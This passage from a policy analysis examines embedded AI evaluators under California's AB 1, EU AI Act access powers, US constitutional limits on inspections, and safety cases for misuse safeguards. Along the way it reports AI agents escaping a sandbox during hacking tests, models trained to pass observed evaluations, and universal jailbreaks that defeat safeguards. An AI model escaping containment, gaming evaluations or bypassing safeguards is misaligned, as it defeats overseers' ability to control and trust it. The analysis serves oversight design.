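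More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Under its conditions, an evaluation organisation could not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or take any payment that depends on its findings. The signatories also want each company to host several organisations with different expertise and let them tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

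State assignment would meet some of these conditions almost automatically, since a company that doesn't award the contracts can't reward a friendly evaluator with another one. Money could still be a problem. METR used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units AI companies use to bill for their models) to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. If California paid its evaluators' salaries but the developer paid for computing, the developer could limit an investigation by delaying approval of more credits.

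GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes evaluators who can use a developer's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee can. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends starting with how the company monitors its AI agents, which permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developer intends. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear route for urgent warnings.

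Under AB 1, an urgent warning would most naturally go to the Office of Emergency Services, because the office could act on it. Suppose an evaluator reads an alert on a Friday night that AI agents have found a way onto the internet. If the evaluator can call the office directly, it could issue an order that weekend. But if the evaluator must first raise the matter with the company and wait for a reply, the state could lose most of the advantage of having an evaluator on site.

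An evaluator also needs to know how the company makes decisions. Logs may show that an alert went off, and a message may show that an engineer worried about it, but managers may have discussed their reasons for resuming testing only in a meeting. A right to attend launch and incident meetings would therefore help a good deal, even though people would speak less openly in some of them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), proposes giving evaluators a definite task, which is to try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses the underlying concern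 that placing an evaluator inside a company does not by itself establish anything.

OpenAI has already tried a voluntary version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. A company that invites its own evaluators can narrow their access between the announcement and the contract. Companies could also lobby the Legislature for narrower terms in a statute, but the result would be public.

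### The Newsom administration's recommendations

AB 1 follows a report that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered. In September 2026 he signed two audit laws, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. One, a later version of McNerney's SB 813, lets the state approve IVOs that developers may hire. According to Moses, an audit under this law is relevant to a company's liability in court but does not settle it. The other, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors from 2029.

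Newsom also issued an executive order on 18 September directing state agencies to speed up both laws and develop recommendations on mandatory verification, embedded auditors, shutdown powers and incident reporting. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI.

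The administration published the result on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and the companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
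- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and a companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, carry out these recommendations and in places go further. AB 1 most clearly goes further on who does the verifying. The governor's list calls for independent verification, which a firm hired by the developer could provide, but AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators and place them inside the company.

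AB 1 is narrower than the report in at least one way, since it applies only to frontier developers, while the governor's proposed standards would apply to all AI companies. Most of the cap on self-improvement is in SB 27, which would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier AI research, and delay or limit their internal use of models that automate such research. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, subject to independent verification. If both bills passed, an embedded evaluator would be well placed to check those figures.

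### The European Union's power to evaluate models

Articles 91 to 93 of the European Union's AI Act let officials demand access to a general-purpose AI model from its provider. They have applied since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules are for models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in AB 1.

The three articles work roughly in sequence:

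1. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that the act requires, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult a board of member states first. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model, or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work.
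3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

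Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers. The act doesn't require it to announce that it has requested documents or started an evaluation, and officials can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the company before they make a formal demand. A company that expects to lose may well cooperate at that stage, so the powers could be effective without the public knowing.

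The European power lets officials examine a model and its documents when they have a reason to, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not place anyone inside the company. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents ran on research models meant for internal use, so the company could have argued that the Commission had no power to evaluate them.

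Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for the external evaluators companies invite, but doesn't specify what that means. They propose a common vocabulary for types and levels of access. Such a vocabulary could also help California's lawmakers, because "access" in a statute might mean a login to the public product or a copy of the unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

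### A federal department as tester, and testing by consent

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the US government do the testing itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

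Choosing the Department of Energy makes some sense because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers, weapons scientists and long experience of keeping secrets. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the evaluation. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did terribly, unless Congress or another agency stepped in. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law.

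The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot make a developer hand over a model, so they rely on developers' consent. The US centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and provide for access to major new models before and after their release.

Government testers have some advantages over private ones. UK AISI argues that independent evaluators have no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to examine and can help developers make their systems safer. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also notes that testers need enough time before release to run rigorous tests and report back. The institute therefore considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final one, but nobody had settled how similar a proxy must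 be. A company that finds the institute's results inconvenient can also supply its next model later or with less information.

| | AB 1 (proposed) | EU AI Act | Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The state | The Commission, which may appoint outside experts | The Department of Energy | The institute, if the developer agrees to testing |
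| Timing | Embedded in the company | When documents fall short or a systemic risk needs investigation | Before release | Mostly before release |
| Access | From inside the company | Documents, the model and source code | Code, training data and weights on request | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Secrecy | No rules in the bill's public summary | Officials and experts must protect trade secrets | Some testing is classified | Set by each agreement |
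| Power to stop a model | State orders to suspend training, use or release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | No release without taking part | None |

These schemes would have applied very differently to the Hugging Face incident. The European and federal powers mainly cover models that reach the market, and OpenAI had not released the models involved. The two institutes could have investigated only if OpenAI had invited them. An evaluator under AB 1 might have seen the first stray messages in May, and the state could have suspended the hacking tests before they resumed in July.

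### Why keep evaluators there all the time?

The main argument for a permanent presence is that much of the danger now comes from what companies do with models before anyone outside can test them. GovAI makes this argument, and events in the summer of 2026 support it. A tester who receives a finished model for two weeks can measure how good it is at hacking but can't check whether the company reviews its alerts at weekends. Charnock and colleagues add that external evaluators often get little access or time, which lowers confidence in their results. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that rise from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

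Continuous presence also makes it harder for a company to stage good behavior for inspectors. A company that knows auditors will arrive in March can improve its practices temporarily in February, but it would have much more trouble keeping up the act all year in front of someone who reads the same messages as the staff.

However, OpenAI's own staff were also there throughout. An internal team saw some of the warning signs in May, but the information did not reach the right leaders in a useful form. A state evaluator could have misread the same signs, or read them correctly and lacked the authority to make anyone stop. I think the evaluator would have had a somewhat better chance, mainly because their job would not have depended on finishing the hacking tests.

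One risk of having evaluators stay at a company is capture. A person who works beside a company's engineers for a year may start to share their assumptions or hope to join them. Bank supervisors have had this problem with resident examiners, and aviation regulators have had it with inspectors at Boeing. The AI field is small, and people often move between companies, government and policy groups. According to the contributor list in Ziosi, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, one of the report's writers has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it.

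The state could rotate evaluators between companies and make them wait a year or two before working for one they had evaluated. But rotation loses knowledge of a company's systems that may have taken months to acquire, and a waiting period discourages the most capable people from becoming evaluators. Hosting several organisations at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum suggests, may be a better protection, because a captured evaluator would have to explain why it had missed problems that the others found.

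Evaluators assigned by the state may also become dependent on it. The Attorney General is a sponsor of AB 1 and is suing OpenAI. Engineers who expect an evaluator's notes to reach his office may say as little as possible. They would probably say more if the evaluator could report dangers to the emergency office but other uses of the notes were firmly limited. Such limits could also shield a company that had broken the law, so lawmakers would have to decide how strict to make them.

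Leaks are a more concrete danger. Each evaluator with a staff account adds another person a foreign spy could recruit and another laptop a thief could steal. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, matches types of access with their security risks and possible controls. It covers private evaluators and researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement, so a state scheme would have to adapt it.

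GovAI answers that embedding evaluators can be safer than sending material out, because they work under the company's own security controls and have less need to take anything away. This helps protect the company's secrets but does less to protect the evaluator's. If the developer can watch an evaluator's tests on its own computers, it can learn what the tests look for and train the next model to pass them. *Position* (2025) therefore argues for mutual privacy, in which both sides can protect their secrets. The UK institute has raised the possibility of guarantees that a company will not log its tests. AB 1's evaluators would need something similar, perhaps a separate computing area that the developer's staff cannot monitor.

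Developers may object that these inspections will slow them down. As Bauer-Kahan's office describes AB 1, the developer carries out the risk assessment and the evaluators provide oversight. Under a licence, by contrast, the developer would have to wait for an official to approve each model. A company with good assessments might lose very little time. The delay would come from doing the assessments, particularly if a company produces a new internal version every week and has to treat each one as a new model. The state could allow a short update for small changes and require a full assessment when a model's abilities increase sharply. Evaluators inside the company could also start work on early versions, which would ease the UK institute's problem of having too little time at the end.

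It is less clear whether California has staff with the necessary expertise. The Office of Emergency Services mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under AB 1, it might have to decide whether to shut down a model that millions of people were using, an hour after receiving a report that an AI agent had escaped. A mistaken order could interrupt hospitals and businesses, and officials who feared that might wait too long. The bill would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply some of the missing expertise, and the office could also call the evaluators, who would already know the company's systems. Britain's institute shows that a government can recruit capable testers, but it was able to build its team before it had to decide at short notice whether to turn a model off.

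## Legal limits on inspection in the United States

An AI developer could ask a court to block an inspection of its offices. The US Constitution limits searches of businesses, the taking of trade secrets, compelled speech and the transfer of public power to private bodies. Congress can also override a state's audit law. No court has yet ruled on a mandatory audit of a frontier developer, so lawyers have to reason from cases in other industries, such as plumbing, hotels and pesticides.

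### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the back area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned him away because he had no warrant. The safety statute allowed inspections without one, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment required one. Such a warrant is easy to get, because an inspector can show a judge that the company was chosen under a neutral plan, such as a schedule of visits to firms in a dangerous trade, and doesn't need evidence that it broke the law.

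Owners in a "closely regulated" industry have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police without a warrant had searched a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
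3. The law tells owners what to expect and limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope, so that it can stand in for a warrant.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) dealt with businesses outside that exception. A city ordinance let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance to have a neutral decision maker review the demand, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. An officer who reasonably suspects tampering may seize the register in the meantime, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*.

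The FRONTIER Act may not give developers that chance early enough. A developer might refuse an IVO's request for a month of sandbox alerts because it thinks the request is too broad. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect a fine, so a judge would eventually examine the request. But the daily fines could run from the first refusal, so a developer that lost after 60 days could owe $60 million. Congress could avoid this problem by pausing the fines while a judge decides.

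*Patel* probably still applies to the bill, even though an IVO is a private firm and the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them. An audit that the law requires a developer to allow looks similar. This problem doesn't arise for the auditors that six companies accepted under the White House accord, because a company can consent to a search.

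### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

By the time of *Patel*, the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A frontier developer would find it harder to argue that its business poses no such risk, because several laws define the risks of its product in terms of mass death and its own safety framework describes how it tries to prevent them.

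The other factors are less favourable to inspectors. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent a dispute over a Kansas dog business back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. The factors it identified include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and the potential threat (Animal Legal & Historical Center). AI developers have no history of warrantless inspections. The regulation is recent, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. But California, New York and Illinois now have closely related laws, and the FRONTIER Act would add much more regulation. It would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement each year and paying a fee (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

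The AI industry's newness alone should not exclude it from the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court observed that if only an industry's age mattered, a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power could never qualify. A comprehensive federal statute might therefore bring AI within the exception, but a state law that added inspections to a few disclosure rules would be less likely to do so.

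Courts have not settled how far the exception reaches into technology companies. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes cities demanding large amounts of data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb in the name of regulation. In 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that would have required Airbnb to hand over host data every month. More recently, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* that a trial judge had defined closely regulated industries too broadly. The Chamber represents businesses and has an interest in a narrow exception, but its objection shows that the boundary is still in dispute.

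AB 1's embedded evaluators face an additional legal problem, because *Burger* concerned an inspection visit rather than a continuous presence. Maine requires lobster boats to carry GPS trackers that report their location around the clock, and lobstermen have asked the Supreme Court to hear their challenge. In a brief supporting them, the Manhattan Institute argues that *Burger* allows inspections within clear limits but not continuous surveillance. If the courts accepted that argument, a law that let evaluators read any employee's messages at any hour would be vulnerable to challenge. California could reduce the risk by listing the systems an evaluator may use and limiting searches to questions of catastrophic risk. It could also cite nuclear plants, where resident federal inspectors work every day, though those plants are licensed and the bill's public summary mentions no licence for AI.

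A developer might also claim that requiring it to host a permanent evaluator takes part of its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court added that the government can generally require health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or other benefit without taking property. A licensing requirement would help California here too, because the state could make inspection a condition of the licence.

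### What changes if the inspector needs a warrant or a subpoena

Losing the exception would delay most inspections rather than prevent them. An agency can issue a subpoena without evidence of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be relevant, specific and not unreasonably burdensome, and the company can contest it before a judge. A few weeks of argument would matter little for a yearly audit.

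Delaying an inspection over a legal dispute would matter much more during an incident, because logs can disappear in the meantime and AI agents that have escaped a sandbox can do more damage. Lawmakers could require a company to preserve its logs from the moment an inspector asks for them, much as police can secure a hotel register. An emergency can also justify an inspection without a warrant, but an agency could not count on that exception if it suspected only that a company's monitoring was weak.

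A subpoena mainly produces documents and testimony. It would not ordinarily let an evaluator spend a week trying to make a model escape from a sandbox. To run such tests, an agency would need a statute authorising them and, if the company objected, probably a warrant.

Activity logs may also contain customers' conversations, which the company's consent doesn't necessarily allow the government to read. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that compelling cloud companies to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly where users encrypted it. An audit law could avoid much of this dispute by requiring the company to remove customers' identities before an evaluator sees the logs.

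### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' products. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

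| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Disclosure on terms set out in advance | No |

Where there was a taking, Monsanto's remedy was compensation. It could not stop the disclosure merely because the government had not paid yet.

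If an audit law promises secrecy, a developer can show an inspector how its classifiers work without losing the secret, because the inspector must keep it. But if the government later publishes the secret, it may have to compensate the developer for the secret's value. A law that told developers from the start which findings would become public would reduce the government's financial risk, and companies would oppose it more strongly.

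Lawmakers can't be sure that a warning is enough. Monsanto had some choice, since it submitted data in return for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. An AI developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, while a regulator would compare it to pesticides. In 2002, the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, but its judges disagreed about the reasons.

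The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports and supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act once the Under Secretary has them. The exemption does not mention copies sent to state attorneys general, who may be subject to their own states' public-records laws. It also does not cover the yearly compliance audit, although federal law already protects much confidential business information. The sponsors could close both gaps by adding a sentence or two.

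The first AI case on these questions concerns a much milder law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge found xAI "not likely to succeed" on its takings claim, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. A developer objecting to an audit could do better by naming a specific document and explaining how a competitor would use it.

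### Handing over records and publishing opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people, including companies, speak. An order to write and publish a risk assessment raises a question about speech because the company has to say something it might not otherwise have said. An order to hand over existing records, such as a log of alerts, usually raises questions about searches instead.

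A reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the reports stay confidential. California once required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments were not public, because companies had to give opinions on which lawful content might hurt children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies report to the state on how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

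Frontier AI laws are easier to defend in court because they require disclosures about weapons, hacking and loss of control, not about the company's view of its users' opinions. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. A test result, such as a model completing 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fits that description well, but a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable fits it less well because experts could disagree about it. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to publish the results and leaving the judgement about acceptable risk to the auditor.

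The FRONTIER Act also requires the developer to publish the auditor's report, including criticism the developer may think is wrong. If the Under Secretary published the report instead, most of the objection to this requirement would be removed, because the government would be speaking for itself.

In the AB 2013 case, the judge treated the required summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate standard, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding than its other claims. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected the Ninth Circuit to rule later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). That ruling could matter more to AI audits than the original decision, because it would bind federal trial courts in California.

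Orders to withdraw a model also raise the question of whether a model is speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system with proper procedures, though they acknowledge that the law on software is unsettled. A developer that persuaded a court that its model is speech would first challenge the FRONTIER Act's limits on court review of provisional orders.

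### How much power a private auditor can have

Congress can use private experts, but it can't let them regulate other people without government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the role of a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy, because the company advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

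The hardest recent disputes concern FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the commission could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the commission had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. The court let FINRA's hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's powers as a whole are constitutional.

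An IVO would have less power than FINRA because it could demand records, recommend repairs and refer a company to the government, but couldn't fine the company or shut down a model. The bill looks fairly safe legally as written, and the risk lies in the Under Secretary's future rules on mandatory corrections. If a rule made every IVO recommendation binding immediately, an IVO could order a developer to stop training a model without any official's approval. A short government review before each recommendation took effect would probably fix this, though it would slow corrections somewhat.

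### Federal attempts to override state audit laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also exclude the states from a whole subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. It would not affect general laws that don't target AI developers, or rules on how people and businesses use AI.

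The word "new" has produced two readings. The Foundation for American Innovation writes that the bill would take precedence over new state laws. But the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, and all three already exist. The clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which supports the sponsors' reading. On that reading, the main state measures would fare as follows:

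| State measure | Probable result under section 9 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Blocked |
| Illinois's annual audits | Blocked |
| AB 1's embedded evaluators | Blocked |
| AB 1's orders to suspend a model | Not clearly covered |
| California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI | Allowed to continue |

The fourth result is surprising. Section 9 covers what developers must disclose and whom they must let in, but it doesn't mention orders to stop. Section 8 makes the federal emergency procedure exclusive only among federal officials. A developer could still argue that a state order conflicts with the federal scheme, and the outcome would be hard to predict. In return, state attorneys general could sign up for federal incident reports and IVO reports, and could sue developers that break the federal rules.

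The earlier Great American AI Act draft, which its sponsors never introduced, went further. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, not only laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that a court would apply this only to the frontier safety laws, as some commentators expected. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so there is no precedent for interpreting it. The draft defined development as what happens before deployment, which would clearly include the training that AB 1 regulates.

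Bullock supports replacing state laws with a federal system because federal agencies have far more expertise. Illinois's law, for example, gives no agency explicit power to write audit rules and refers instead to "generally accepted auditing standards". Industry groups want a single rulebook to reduce costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

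The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force must file suit and persuade a judge to grant an injunction. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides certain state AI laws where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

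The main lawsuit, xAI's case against Colorado's AI Act, tested very little. The act dealt with discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophic risk. The Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI accused Colorado of regulating companies in other states and burdening interstate commerce. A California developer could make the same argument against Illinois's audits. The developer would have to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the farms were outside the state.

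State audit laws remain in place for now, and momentum in Congress has turned in their favour. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and it may be difficult to decide which law is more protective. For example, Illinois might require audits of more companies, while the federal law gave auditors better access. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision, and Illinois's audit requirement might remain in force under only one of those approaches.

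## How a claim that safeguards work becomes something an auditor can test

An auditor with the right to enter a company still needs a definite claim to check. "Our safeguards prevent help with biological weapons" is too vague because it doesn't specify who might ask for help, through which product, or how often the safeguards may fail. If a tester got one dangerous answer in a million tries, it would be unclear whether the claim was false.

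### Making the claim specific

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a narrower standard in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The developer of such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

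That settles whose behaviour matters, but "significantly" could still mean almost anything. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the remaining steps for a hypothetical developer. An auditor who followed their approach might end up with something like this (the testing figures are invented):

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An epidemic that starts with a deliberately released pathogen |
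| Route | A novice with less than $30,000 spends months asking the public assistant how to make it |
| Control | Classifiers screen every request and answer, and the company bans suspicious accounts |
| Pass mark | Skilled testers need at least half a day, on average, to obtain each dangerous answer |
| Evidence | Timed attacks by 20 paid testers, and records showing that the same classifiers ran on all public traffic |
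| What would refute it | A tester finds a trick that unlocks most of the dangerous answers in an afternoon, or the auditor finds public traffic that the classifiers never screened |

Setting the pass mark is the hardest step. Requiring zero bypasses would be unrealistic, since the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). But a company that just picks a pass mark of half a day has no reason to prefer it to an hour or a week. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends connecting test results to an estimate of risk and using that estimate to set the pass mark.

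Clymer and colleagues make that connection through the attacker's time. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can make use of 10 a day. With an unguarded model, the project takes 20 days. If each answer also costs half a day of trickery, it takes 120 days, and many people who would have persisted for three weeks will give up. The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

expected harm = a × D × P

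Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage each success would do, and P is the average chance of success, given how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates the expected annual harm once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

With 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the results might be:

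| | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 100 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.15% | 150 | 50 |

If the company's limit is 60 added deaths, the guarded assistant passes at the assumed 10 attempts a year but fails if there are really 15, because it then adds 75 deaths. An auditor can check how many hours the testers worked, but can do little to check how many people will try to start an epidemic next year. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

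### Safety cases

The full argument, from the top claim down to the test results, is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

The top claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set limit. Three claims support it:

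- The assistant can't raise the risk above the limit by any other route.
- On this route, the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Each of these needs its own evidence. The second, for instance, depends partly on a promise to correct a weakened safeguard within a month. The researchers simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be much too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days.

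Laying out the argument this way shows an auditor where it is weakest. In this example, the evidence that no other route matters is expert judgement about the results of capability tests. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is mostly the developer's own policies. An auditor with limited time should probably spend more time on those two claims than on repeating the attacks on the classifiers.

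*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help, even without safeguards. In a control case, the model is capable enough, and the developer argues that its safeguards contain the danger. Inability cases are simpler to audit, but developers lose that option as their models improve.

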